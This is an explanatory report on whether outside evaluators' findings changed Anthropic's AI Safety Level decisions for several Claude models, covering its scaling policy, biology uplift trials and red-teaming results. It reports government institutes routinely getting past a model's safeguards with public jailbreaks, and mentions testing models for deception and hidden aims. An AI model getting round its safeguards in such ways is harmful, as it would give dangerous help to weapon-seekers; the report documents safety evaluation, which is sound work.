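# Whether outside testers' findings changed Anthropic's AI Safety Level determinations

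## How Anthropic sets a safety level, and how an outside tester could change it

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. Before releasing a new Claude model, Anthropic tests whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe, then decides how strongly to protect it. The rules for that decision are in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary public commitment dating from September 2023. The policy groups protections into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at higher levels. A determination is Anthropic's formal decision about which level applies to a model.

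Anthropic's staff do much of the testing, but consultancies, biosecurity groups, government institutes and independent evaluators also take part. Some write tests, some grade them, and some probe the models directly. Anthropic cites their work when it explains its determinations, but whether the work changes them is harder to establish, because Anthropic arranges much of the outside testing, summarises the results for the public and makes the decision itself.

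### The levels and the weapons threshold

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) modelled the levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological material. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. A level originally described both models and safeguards, but since October 2024 it has meant only a set of safeguards. These consist of a deployment standard, which covers how people use the model, and a security standard, which protects the model's weights (the trained model's numerical parameters) from theft.

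ASL-2 is the baseline. At this level, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, requires the company to publish a model card, enforce a usage policy, train the model to refuse harmful requests, run automated misuse detection and give people a way to report vulnerabilities. ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic attackers.

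ASL-3 requires much more. Anthropic must show that the deployed system withstands persistent attempts at misuse, with several layers of defence and quick repairs when someone gets past them. It must also show, through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards), that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently. For security, the model weights must be safe from criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, though not from a state programme that targets Anthropic specifically. Anthropic expected this to take roughly 5–10% of its employees.

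Version 2.2 still left ASL-4 largely unwritten. Anthropic said that the security half of ASL-4 would guard against theft by states and promised the rest in a later update. When Anthropic determined that a model did not need ASL-4, it was therefore judging the model's abilities before it had fully specified the safeguards.

A model moves from one level to the next when it reaches a capability threshold, a described dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. The most important threshold for outside testing concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic labels it CBRN-3 and defines it as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Its example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Anthropic compares the model's help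 with what the same people could do using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year but no specialist expertise at the start.

Anthropic acknowledges in footnotes to Version 2.2 that this comparison is hard to make in practice and that it does not know how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a more detailed list of worrying capabilities, which it considers sensitive and planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Some outside testers may therefore use a more precise definition than the public has.

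A model reaches the next threshold, CBRN-4, if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic describes this as letting a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approach the performance of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic expected this threshold to require ASL-4. Separate thresholds cover models that can automate AI research.

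### From the first tests to the decision

Under Version 2.2, Anthropic first makes a preliminary check of a new model, and it carries out a comprehensive assessment only if the model is "notably more capable" than the last one it assessed. This means either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated refinements. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more computation. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, can also order an assessment at their discretion.

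Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes one such assessment. The company's Frontier Red Team tested several snapshots of each model from different points in training. The team included "helpful-only" snapshots, which were not trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities. Some snapshots did better on weapons questions and others on hacking or autonomous work, so the team combined all their scores in one capability report.

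A second group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, then critiqued the report. Anthropic calls this an independent review, and it may well be independent of the Frontier Red Team, but both groups work for Anthropic. The report and the critique went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive. Meanwhile, more evidence came in from automated tests, trials with human participants, outside red-teamers and "third-party assessments". Near the end, Anthropic consulted outside experts on the final results. The Frontier Red Team issued the last version of its report, the stress-testing team commented on it, and the two officers made the determination.

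Anthropic also sent the report to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the RSP describes as an external body. Version 2.2 requires the two officers to share their decision with both before deployment, but not to get anyone's agreement. The Trust is not an outside tester, because it reads the assessment but does not examine the model.

An outsider can take part in this process early, by shaping a test or its pass mark, or midway, by producing a result that goes into the capability report. The consultation on final results comes closest to the decision but is the least documented. Anthropic does not name the experts or report their advice or any change that followed. The timing of the government institutes' involvement is also unclear. Anthropic wrote that they "will also receive" a lightly redacted copy of the capability report, which suggests that they did not have the final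 version when the company finished the card.

### Ruling a threshold out, and ruling it in

Anthropic divides its tests into two kinds. A rule-out evaluation is meant to show that a model is safely below a threshold, because a model that cannot do even this task lacks the dangerous ability. A rule-in evaluation is harder and is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. Rule-in evaluations are expensive, since they typically compare people with and without the model. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out evaluations.

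To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic has to make a positive case that it is sufficiently far below the Capability Threshold. If it cannot, then under Version 2.2 "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", even if nobody has proved that the model is dangerous. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic justified caution by saying that no one can yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. A test can reveal an ability, but a poor score may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly or stopped too soon.

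So the higher level can apply to a model that has not been shown to reach the capability threshold. Anthropic calls this precautionary activation, and used it to place Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025.

For the ASL-3 weapons threshold the Claude 4 system card lists six biology tests. Outsiders had a hand in every one of them.

| Test | What outsiders contributed | Mark that Anthropic used |
|---|---|---|
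| Bioweapons acquisition trial: people plan with or without the model | SepalAI and Mercor supplied participants; Deloitte graded the plans | Acceptable risk at an uplift of 2.8 times or less; significant added risk at 5 times or more |
| Expert red-teaming | Deloitte biosecurity staff questioned the models over three days and wrote a report | None; the experts gave a judgement |
| Long-form virology tasks for AI agents | SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped to develop them | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in |
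| Virology questions with images | SecureBio wrote them and measured how experts score | The average expert score, 22.1% |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Deloitte staff wrote them; outside experts graded the answers | As good as experts on more than 80% of 33 questions |
| Laboratory-biology questions (LAB-Bench) | The research organisation FutureHouse published them | Human level or better on all four parts |

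Uplift in the first row is the average score of people with the model divided by the average score of people without it. The virology tasks in the third row show the rule-out and rule-in logic most clearly, because they leave a middle zone between 50% and 80% where Anthropic says further evaluation is needed. A result in that zone is inconclusive, but it makes it harder to keep the lower safety level.

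Expert red-teaming has no numerical threshold, so the specialists' opinion is itself the evidence. An outside tester can therefore influence the determination more, in either direction, and the people who make it have more freedom to interpret what the tester wrote.

A single failed rule-out test does not automatically raise a level. Anthropic used a public programming task by METR, a non-profit evaluator, to check whether models could do software work that takes a person two to eight hours. Anthropic counted the ability as safely absent if fewer than 20% of attempts succeeded. Both Claude 4 models exceeded that threshold. Anthropic then declared the task saturated, meaning that it could no longer rule anything out, and based its conclusion about autonomy on harder tests. The officers judge the whole case, and the policy lets them decide when doubt has become too great.

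### How far the policy binds the deciders to outside input

The 2023 policy gave outsiders most of their influence at the design stage. Anthropic committed to developing its biological threat models with "a number of world-class biosecurity experts". It developed its autonomy tests in consultation with the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, which later became METR. The policy set the trigger for a pause in advance. If a model passed half of the listed tasks, succeeding at least once in ten tries on each, Anthropic would have to pause training unless the next level's security measures were ready. During the pause, Anthropic could still conclude that the test had been too cautious and replace it.

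That policy also allowed Anthropic to deploy an ASL-3 model only if "world-class experts" had red-teamed the deployment thoroughly and failed to extract seriously dangerous help. It did not require those experts to come from outside the company. External audits appeared only in its tentative sketch of ASL-4.

Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, replaced the fixed triggers with the positive case described above. Anthropic argued that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one. The change made the assessment more flexible, but it also moved power from whoever helped write the test to whoever weighs the evidence afterwards.

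The same version introduced the wording on outside findings that applied to Claude Opus 4. Findings from partner organisations and external evaluations "should also be incorporated into the final assessment, when available". The policy does not require Anthropic to wait for late findings or specify how much weight findings must carry. Anthropic "will" seek outside input while developing and conducting its assessments, but "may also solicit external expert input prior to making final decisions". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination", and for "high-stakes issues" they "will likely" ask for internal and external feedback first.

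Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) left the rules on outside findings and on who decides as they were, and so did Version 2.2. Neither version contains a duty to follow outside advice, or to explain publicly why the officers rejected it. An annual third-party review does look at whether Anthropic kept to the policy, but it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic must also notify a US government body when a model needs more than ASL-2, which gives the government information and no say in the matter. (Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a section on external review.)

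Outside testers therefore have to persuade the officers. Their findings can still be very persuasive, because the officers must be satisfied that a model is below the threshold, and that is hard to claim when a credible specialist reports otherwise.

### Kinds of outside tester

The outsiders differ a good deal in how independent they are. The firms and groups that help Anthropic build, staff or grade its own tests are the least independent. Deloitte, a professional services firm, appears in four of the six rows above, as author, grader and red-teamer. In the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic explicitly mentions contracting only for the trial participants from SepalAI and Mercor, but the other firms were evidently doing work it had ordered. Anthropic chose the questions for this work and published the results in its own words. The public version of Deloitte's red-teaming report on the two Claude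 4 models is a three-sentence summary.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is a partial exception. It published a paper on its virology questions, including the experts' score, and several major AI companies share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, so Anthropic could not easily adjust it to suit one model. But Anthropic ran the test on Claude, which made the result Anthropic's finding rather than SecureBio's. Deloitte's experts, by contrast, questioned Claude directly and reached their own view.

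Government testers are less closely tied to Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute and later CAISI, are public bodies with their own budgets. They jointly tested Claude Opus 4 before release, covering CBRN weapons, hacking and autonomy. Anthropic describes their assessments as independent but gives none of their results in its passage on this testing.

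The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, has evaluated Claude models for nuclear and radiological risk since February 2024 under a formal partnership. To protect nuclear secrets, it gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance," so the people who determine the safety level do not see the detailed evidence. Anthropic does not publish the results.

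Independent evaluators include METR, which concentrates on what models can do autonomously, and Apollo Research, which tests them for deception and hidden aims. Their work is more relevant to the thresholds for automated AI research and the risk that a model pursues its own goals than to weapons. Version 2.2 sets no terms for their fees or right to publish, so their freedom depends on what each agrees with Anthropic. A METR task in a system card does not mean that METR tested the model; Anthropic itself ran the programming task described above.

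### Four questions for each model

Whether an outsider changed a determination comes down to four questions about the model concerned:

1. What was Anthropic's position before the outside results came in?
2. What did the outsiders find, and when did the people deciding receive it?
3. What did Anthropic decide, and which evidence did it cite?
4. Would the remaining evidence have led to the same decision?

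A company can lean towards a safety level well before the tests are finished, so Anthropic's earlier position matters. Anthropic was already building ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, when it published its plans for them, seven months before it applied them to Claude Opus 4. A company whose safeguards are nearly ready gives up less by admitting it cannot rule out that its model has crossed a threshold.

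A finding can have influenced the decision only if it reached the officers before they made it, and the dates needed to check this are often missing. The Claude 4 system card, for example, gives the length of Deloitte's red-teaming but no date for its report. Citations are also an imperfect guide to influence. Anthropic may cite a finding that only confirmed what its staff already believed, and a classified result that it cannot describe may have influenced the decision more than readers can tell.

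The last question is the hardest, partly because of the rule-out logic. Suppose, to simplify, that a model stays at ASL-2 only if every serious line of evidence is reassuring. A worrying finding from an outside tester then changes the level only if all the other evidence is reassuring. If Anthropic's own tests are also worrying, the level goes up regardless of the outside finding.

The answer also depends on which outside contributions are removed. If every test that outsiders helped to write, staff or grade is removed, none of the six biology tests for Claude 4 is left. This shows how heavily Anthropic relies on outside labour and expertise, but a firm that grades answers following Anthropic's design has not necessarily told it anything unwelcome. It is more useful to ask whether the case for the decision would still hold if only the conclusions that outsiders reached for themselves were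 removed, such as a red-teaming report or an institute's own assessment.

Outside findings can also help keep a level down. Anthropic needs a positive case for staying at the lower level, and a specialist's reassurance may supply evidence that its own tests could not. This influence is easy to overlook because the model is released under the same safeguards as its predecessor. For the ASL-4 weapons threshold, Anthropic had a bioengineering and biosecurity expert question Claude Opus 4 over two days, and it cited that red-teaming among its reasons for ruling the level out.

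## Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet: outside tests of models that stayed at ASL-2

Between June 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic released three models that government institutes had already tested: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an upgraded version with the same name, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic kept all three at ASL-2. Nothing published suggests that outside testers found a reason to raise the level, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet they supplied part of the case for keeping it at ASL-2.

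### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet under its original 2023 policy, which called for a full evaluation once a model's effective compute had grown fourfold since the last full evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, the new model had less than four times the effective compute of Claude 3 Opus, the last model to be fully evaluated. Anthropic therefore started by assuming that ASL-2 still applied, and its policy did not require further testing. It tested the model anyway, partly to improve its methods and partly because it had promised governments to test major models before release.

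For each risk area, Anthropic set "thresholds of concern", scores that would suggest the model was getting close to ASL-3. If the model exceeded one, Anthropic planned to convene a council of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the leaders of its evaluations and outside subject experts to decide whether the model needed more intensive testing or stronger protections. The model exceeded none of the thresholds. Outside experts would have joined the decision only after the model had exceeded a threshold in Anthropic's own tests.

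UK AISI tested a near-final version of the model and shared its results with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). METR did an initial exploration of what the model could do autonomously. Anthropic named both testers in the addendum but did not report their findings or say when it received them. UK AISI had finished its tests by launch, according to Anthropic's launch announcement.

In the same announcement, Anthropic attributed the ASL-2 conclusion to "our red teaming assessments". None of the reasons it gave for ASL-2 depended on the work of UK AISI or METR, so the decision would almost certainly have been the same without that work. An alarming result from UK AISI might have changed the decision, but there is no sign that the institute reported one.

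### The criticism about shallow access

A model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it. To account for this in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic measured how often the model refused and used what it called "internal research techniques" to get answers despite the refusals. This let it estimate how a helpful-only version would have done. Anthropic acknowledged that its results might still understate such a version's abilities, because safety training can make a model hedge.

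In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from the day of the release, Stein-Perlman (2024) argued that UK AISI probably had only "maximally shallow access" to the model, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper and had described its techniques for getting past refusals as internal. Testers with such access might fail to draw out a dangerous ability that users would eventually find, since users have much more time and will have better techniques later. Stein-Perlman contrasted this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testing groups turn its safety filters down or off.

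The argument about UK AISI is an inference from Anthropic's silence, and the institute may have had better access than Anthropic mentioned. Anthropic's model card for the October model does not describe the institutes' access either. The closest thing to a reply was the testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which Deloitte's experts questioned a helpful-only version as well as the standard one. Anthropic did not say whether the government institutes could do the same.

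If the criticism is right, a test done with poor access that finds no dangerous ability adds little to the positive case Anthropic needs for keeping a model at the lower level. Any dangerous ability that such a test does find is still valid evidence. The criticism has a limited effect on the June determination, because Anthropic did not cite UK AISI's results as a reason for it.

### The joint test of October 2024

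Much more is public about the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested it before release and later published a detailed technical report. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes this as the first time the two institutes had shared results from parallel tests of an unreleased model.

The institutes ran separate tests and helped each other improve the methods and interpret the findings. The tests covered biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. Some tests were questions with known answers. In others, the model worked as an agent. It received a task and software tools, proposed a command, received the output and tried again until it succeeded or ran out of steps. UK AISI's staff also gave the model hints on some tasks it had failed, to find out how much human help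 it needed. Both institutes tested the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get round a model's refusals.

For comparison, the institutes used the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. The June version and GPT-4o had been public for months, so their results gave some idea of what people could already do with existing models. The institutes tuned their agents particularly for the two Claude models, which made the comparison with OpenAI's models less fair but also made the testers less likely to miss a real increase in dangerous ability.

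The published biology results come only from US AISI, because UK AISI withheld its own. US AISI used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, the laboratory-biology test that Anthropic also used. The model did significantly worse than human experts at planning molecular cloning, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures. It matched them at reading tables. On questions about DNA and protein sequences it did slightly better than the experts, but only when US AISI gave it programming tools for biology. Without the tools it did much worse than the experts, so testing it only that way would have missed an ability that ordinary users with the same tools could have had.

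US AISI's questions tested skills that both legitimate researchers and weapon-makers would need, not knowledge of biological weapons, and it acknowledged that multiple-choice scores are only a preliminary guide to success in a laboratory. The published part of the joint test therefore did not directly address whether the model would significantly help a novice make a weapon, which is the question behind the ASL-3 weapons threshold. UK AISI may have had better unpublished evidence on that point, which Anthropic could have seen.

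The main scores in the other capability domains are below. A cyber task counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: 29 cyber tasks for a technical non-expert | 90% | 82% |
| UK AISI: 14 cyber tasks for an apprentice with one to three years' experience | 36% | 29% |
| US AISI: Cybench, 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
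| US AISI: improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human result | 57% | 48% |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% |

Most of these gains are small. On the apprentice tasks, the gap between 36% and 29% is one task out of 14. US AISI found no difference on Cybench larger than the measurement error, and the improvement over the June model on the machine-learning tasks was not statistically significant.

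The hints made the limits of the model's cyber ability clearer. In one apprentice-level task, the model had to break into a website by tampering with a cookie, a small file the site uses to recognise a visitor. Even after UK AISI gave it the right strategy and part of the code, it could not write a working attack. In a harder task, it consistently found two of three weaknesses but showed no sign of being able to exploit the essential one.

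US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a shorter summary of the joint test, reports that public jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. UK AISI could also routinely get past them, using public jailbreaks and some of its own. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness.

### When Anthropic had the joint findings, and what it did with them

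US AISI and UK AISI gave Anthropic their "initial findings" before the release on 22 October 2024 and published their report four weeks later, on 19 November. (One passage in the report puts the release on 10 October, but the report's introduction and the date in the model's technical name both point to 22 October.) The dates on which Anthropic received the findings and settled the level are not public. Anthropic could have used the initial findings, but they may have arrived after it had effectively made its decision.

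Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, published with the model, names the two institutes and says that METR carried out an independent assessment, but it contains no results from any of the three. Anthropic reported stronger abilities in every risk area but none that required ASL-3, a judgement it described as "based on our analysis". Readers in October could not compare this judgement with the institutes' findings.

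The findings, once published, gave little reason to dispute the ASL-2 determination. Anthropic's published threshold for its next model was human-level performance or better on four LAB-Bench question sets. US AISI had found this model well below human experts on three of them. Anthropic had no firm threshold for the cyber scores, since it was still unsure in February 2025 whether cyber risk could be catastrophic.

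The jailbreaks were the most worrying finding. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the results on biology and safeguards raised "alarming questions about the state of AI safety". But under Anthropic's policy, the level depends on what a model can do, so weak safeguards do not raise it, and ASL-2 does not require resistance to persistent attackers. The jailbreaks would have mattered a great deal if the model had reached the weapons threshold, because the built-in safeguards that the institutes tested looked far too weak for ASL-3 on their own.

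The institutes gave no opinion on the model's safety level, and they said their results should not be taken as a sign of whether it was safe or appropriate to release. They also expected real users to find better ways to use the model and get past its safeguards than they had found in their limited testing time. This is close to Stein-Perlman's objection, and it means the modest scores show less about the model's limits than they seem to.

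Anthropic's policy gave the findings little formal weight in any case. The addendum cites the version dated 15 October, a week before the release, which called for Anthropic's final assessment to include any available outside findings. But Anthropic wrote that the upgraded model had not triggered the policy's full evaluation, so arguably no such assessment was required. As in June, Anthropic started from ASL-2 and cited its own tests for staying there. The institutes' findings were consistent with that conclusion and probably did not affect it.

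### Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes the model's evaluation as the company's most rigorous to date. The early results were complicated enough that the Frontier Red Team and the Alignment Stress Testing team exchanged several rounds of criticism instead of the usual one. Anthropic did not disclose which level either team favoured at the start, so its position before the outside results came in is harder to establish than for the 2024 models.

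Anthropic used six types of test for biological weapons and used all six again for the Claude 4 models. Deloitte's red-teamers were the only outsiders involved who formed their own view of the model.

| Test | What outsiders did | Result | Did it help to rule out ASL-3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons acquisition trial | SepalAI supplied one group of participants; Deloitte graded the plans | Uplift of about 2.1 times | Yes: below the 2.8 mark |
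| Expert red-teaming | Deloitte staff questioned the model over three days | Errors that would have prevented real-world success | Yes |
| Long-form virology tasks | SecureBio and Deloitte helped to develop them | 69.7% | No: between the 50% and 80% marks |
| Virology questions with images | SecureBio wrote them; Deloitte experts helped to set the human baseline | Above the human baseline | No |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Outside experts graded the answers | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | Yes: the mark was 27 |
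| LAB-Bench | FutureHouse wrote it | Slightly above the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No: Anthropic called it saturated |

The LAB-Bench result is odd given the joint test. Anthropic decided it could no longer use the benchmark to rule anything out, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only slightly better than a model that, a few months earlier, US AISI had placed well below experts on three of the same four question sets. This may be because the two organisations ran the test differently. For example, Anthropic drew several answers from the model for each question and selected the best. If so, this supports the view that outsiders with limited time can underestimate a model.

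In the acquisition trial, participants had 12 hours over two days to write a detailed plan for obtaining a biological weapon. Everyone could use the internet, and the test group could also use a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. Among SepalAI's participants, the average score was 24% without the model and 50% with it. Among Anthropic's employees, it was 27% without and 57% with. The uplift was therefore about 2.1 in both groups. (The Claude 4 system card, which Anthropic published that May, has a regraded score for the same model.)

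Anthropic had also registered in advance that an average score of 80% in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 abilities, and neither group came near it. One employee with access to the model scored 91%, but according to Anthropic, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

The result was reassuring, but not by a wide margin. To reach an uplift of 2.8, the assisted participants in SepalAI's group would have had to average about 67% instead of 50%. Anthropic gives that 50% a range of 21 percentage points either way, so different participants or a more generous grader could have changed the ratio noticeably. Deloitte's grading therefore mattered, even though Deloitte did not decide what the scores meant.

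The ratio also could not have exceeded 4.2, because the control group scored 24% and the group with the model could score at most 100%. The trial therefore could not have shown the 5 times uplift that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk, however dangerous the model was. Anthropic had worked out that figure for a real-world trial and treated the written plans as a much weaker substitute.

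Deloitte's red-teamers reached a similar view. They were asked to judge whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk, and found it sometimes more accurate and relevant than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet but still prone to critical errors. In its broader summary of the expert red-teaming, Anthropic reported that some experts thought the model failed too often to guide a user through the whole process, while others pointed to notable improvements in parts of it.

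Outside authors also contributed to the autonomy tests. The model succeeded in 4 of 30 attempts (13%) at METR's programming task, and Anthropic acknowledged that this was close to its 20% threshold.

US AISI and UK AISI also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before release, in all the areas that the policy covers. Anthropic wrote of their work, "we drew on this analysis to inform our ASL determination", and had written nothing similar in the two 2024 model cards. The analysis must therefore have reached Anthropic before the decision, but Anthropic did not publish the findings or say which way they pointed. It also sent its capability report to both institutes and to METR for feedback, and consulted unnamed outside experts on the final results.

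Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds. It accepted that the model gave better advice on key steps than its predecessors and made fewer mistakes. But it argued for ASL-2 because the model still made several critical errors over the whole process, and nobody in the trials, with or without the model, had produced a convincing plan free of critical failures.

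Anthropic would probably have reached the same decision without the outsiders' own conclusions, but its case would have been noticeably weaker. Three of the six biology tests could no longer rule out the threshold, and one of the three that could was Deloitte's red-teaming. Without that and the institutes' analysis, Anthropic would have had to rely mainly on the trial and the 33 knowledge questions, both of which outsiders had graded. A report from Deloitte that the model warranted ASL-3 would have been very hard to reconcile with a finding that the model was sufficiently far from the threshold. Deloitte's reassurance therefore probably did more to keep Claude 3.7 Sonnet at ASL-2 than any outside finding did for the two earlier models, although no one can show that the decision depended on it.

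The same tests also persuaded Anthropic that its models were getting close to needing ASL-3 safeguards. While staying at ASL-2, it brought forward extra monitoring and classifiers, which are automated filters for dangerous requests and answers. It warned of "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards" and then decided to prepare those safeguards for the next model. Anthropic (2026) now treats even Claude Haiku 5.5, its small and fast model, as meeting CB-1, the current threshold for significant help with known chemical or biological weapons.

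## Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4: what the outside testers found

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together in May 2025. It put Opus 4, the more capable of the two, under ASL-3 and kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. Both models took the same biology tests, and the same outside firms worked on them. Readers can therefore compare the outsiders' findings on a model that moved up a level with their findings on one that did not.

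For Opus 4, Anthropic only had to acknowledge that the model might pass the weapons threshold. It wrote in the system card that it had not determined that the model did, but that further testing might show that it did. For Sonnet 4, Anthropic had to show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

The table gives the published results. The card describes the test in the last row, but Anthropic's own list of ASL-3 tests leaves it out.

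| Test | Who designed it | Who ran and graded it | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons acquisition trial | Anthropic, with a Deloitte rubric | Anthropic ran it; Deloitte graded it | 63%, an uplift of 2.53 | 42%, an uplift of 1.70 |
| Expert red-teaming | Open-ended | Deloitte | Substantially increased risk in parts of the pathway | No significant increase in harm |
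| Long-form virology tasks | Anthropic, SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | Anthropic | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | SecureBio | Anthropic | Above the expert average | Above the expert average |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Deloitte | Anthropic ran it; outside experts graded it | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 of 33 |
| LAB-Bench | FutureHouse | Anthropic | Human level or better on three parts of four | Close to human level |
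| Evading DNA-synthesis screening | SecureBio | Anthropic | Failed the full task | Failed the full task |

### The bioweapons acquisition trial

Anthropic repeated the trial it had run for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this time with groups of 8 to 10 people hired through SepalAI and Mercor. Participants again had up to two days to write their plans, and Deloitte again graded the plans. The assisted groups used versions of Claude without safeguards, along with a research tool and extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons longer before answering.

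Few companies run trials of this kind. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, listed none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

The control group scored 25% on average, participants using Sonnet 4 scored 42% and those using Opus 4 scored 63%. Dividing by the control score gives an uplift of about 1.7 for Sonnet 4 and 2.5 for Opus 4. Anthropic regarded 2.8 or less as acceptable and 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

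This caution was reasonable, because a small change in either group's score would have raised Opus 4's uplift to the 2.8 threshold. With the control group at 25%, the Opus 4 group needed to score 70%, which is within the range Anthropic gives for it, 63% plus or minus 13 percentage points. With the Opus 4 group at 63%, a control score of 22.5% would also have been enough. Sonnet 4 was much further from the threshold, since even at the top of its range, 53%, its uplift would have been only about 2.1.

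Deloitte's grading rubric also evidently had a large effect on how close a model came to the acceptable mark of 2.8. Anthropic originally reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but after Deloitte updated the rubric, the same model's uplift fell to 1.53. If the old rubric had raised the new models' ratios in the same proportion, Opus 4 would have had an uplift of about 3.5, well over the mark, and Sonnet 4 about 2.3. These figures are only a rough guide, because the effect on different plans might not have been proportional. Anthropic kept the mark at 2.8 without explaining how it related to the new rubric.

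The Claude 4 card omits the 80% mark that Anthropic had used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as well as a lower mark of 50%, below which a score suggested that several key steps were wrong. Opus 4 scored 63%, between the two marks, and Sonnet 4 scored 42%, below both. These marks fit the two decisions better than the ratio does, but this comparison is also uncertain because the rubric changed.

The upper mark of 5 was out of reach unless scores could exceed 100%, as it had been for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, that five times a control score of 25% would be 125%. Anthropic also expressed the mark as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg suggested it might mean the difference between the two scores divided by the assisted score. On that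 definition, Opus 4 had a raw uplift of 0.60, and a perfect plan from every participant would have produced only 0.75.

The Sonnet 4 result was the clearest number in favour of keeping that model at ASL-2, but the participants used an earlier snapshot, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the model it released. Anthropic called the results "initial" and planned more analysis and testing, though it did not expect these to change its determination.

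### Deloitte's red-teaming

Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the new models for three days, as they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and again reported on whether release without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. They tried various scenarios to find where a weapon-maker would get stuck and how far Claude could help.

According to Anthropic's summary, the red-teamers found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a bioweapon. They noted some improvement in Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase harms, and thought it performed much like Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4. Both new models still made critical errors that would have prevented real-world success "for many actors".

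In February, Anthropic had written that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors would have prevented real-world success, without limiting that claim to many actors. The new wording leaves open the possibility that some people could succeed with help from either Claude 4 model. The threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, and Anthropic did not say whether they were among the many actors who would fail.

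Anthropic also reported Deloitte's findings on Sonnet 4 more completely than those on Opus 4. The Sonnet 4 finding addresses whether release without ASL-3 safeguards would add to the risk, which was the question Deloitte had to address. The Opus 4 finding covers only parts of the process. Deloitte may have concluded that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, or it may have left that judgement to Anthropic.

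Other outsiders apparently shared Deloitte's concern. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that several of its external red-teaming partners thought Opus 4 "performed qualitatively differently from any model they had previously tested". *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report on the new safeguards, repeats the claim but with "some" instead of "several". Anthropic did not name these partners or explain what was different about the model. The specialist who tested Opus 4 against the higher ASL-4 threshold was probably not one of them, since they found it about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

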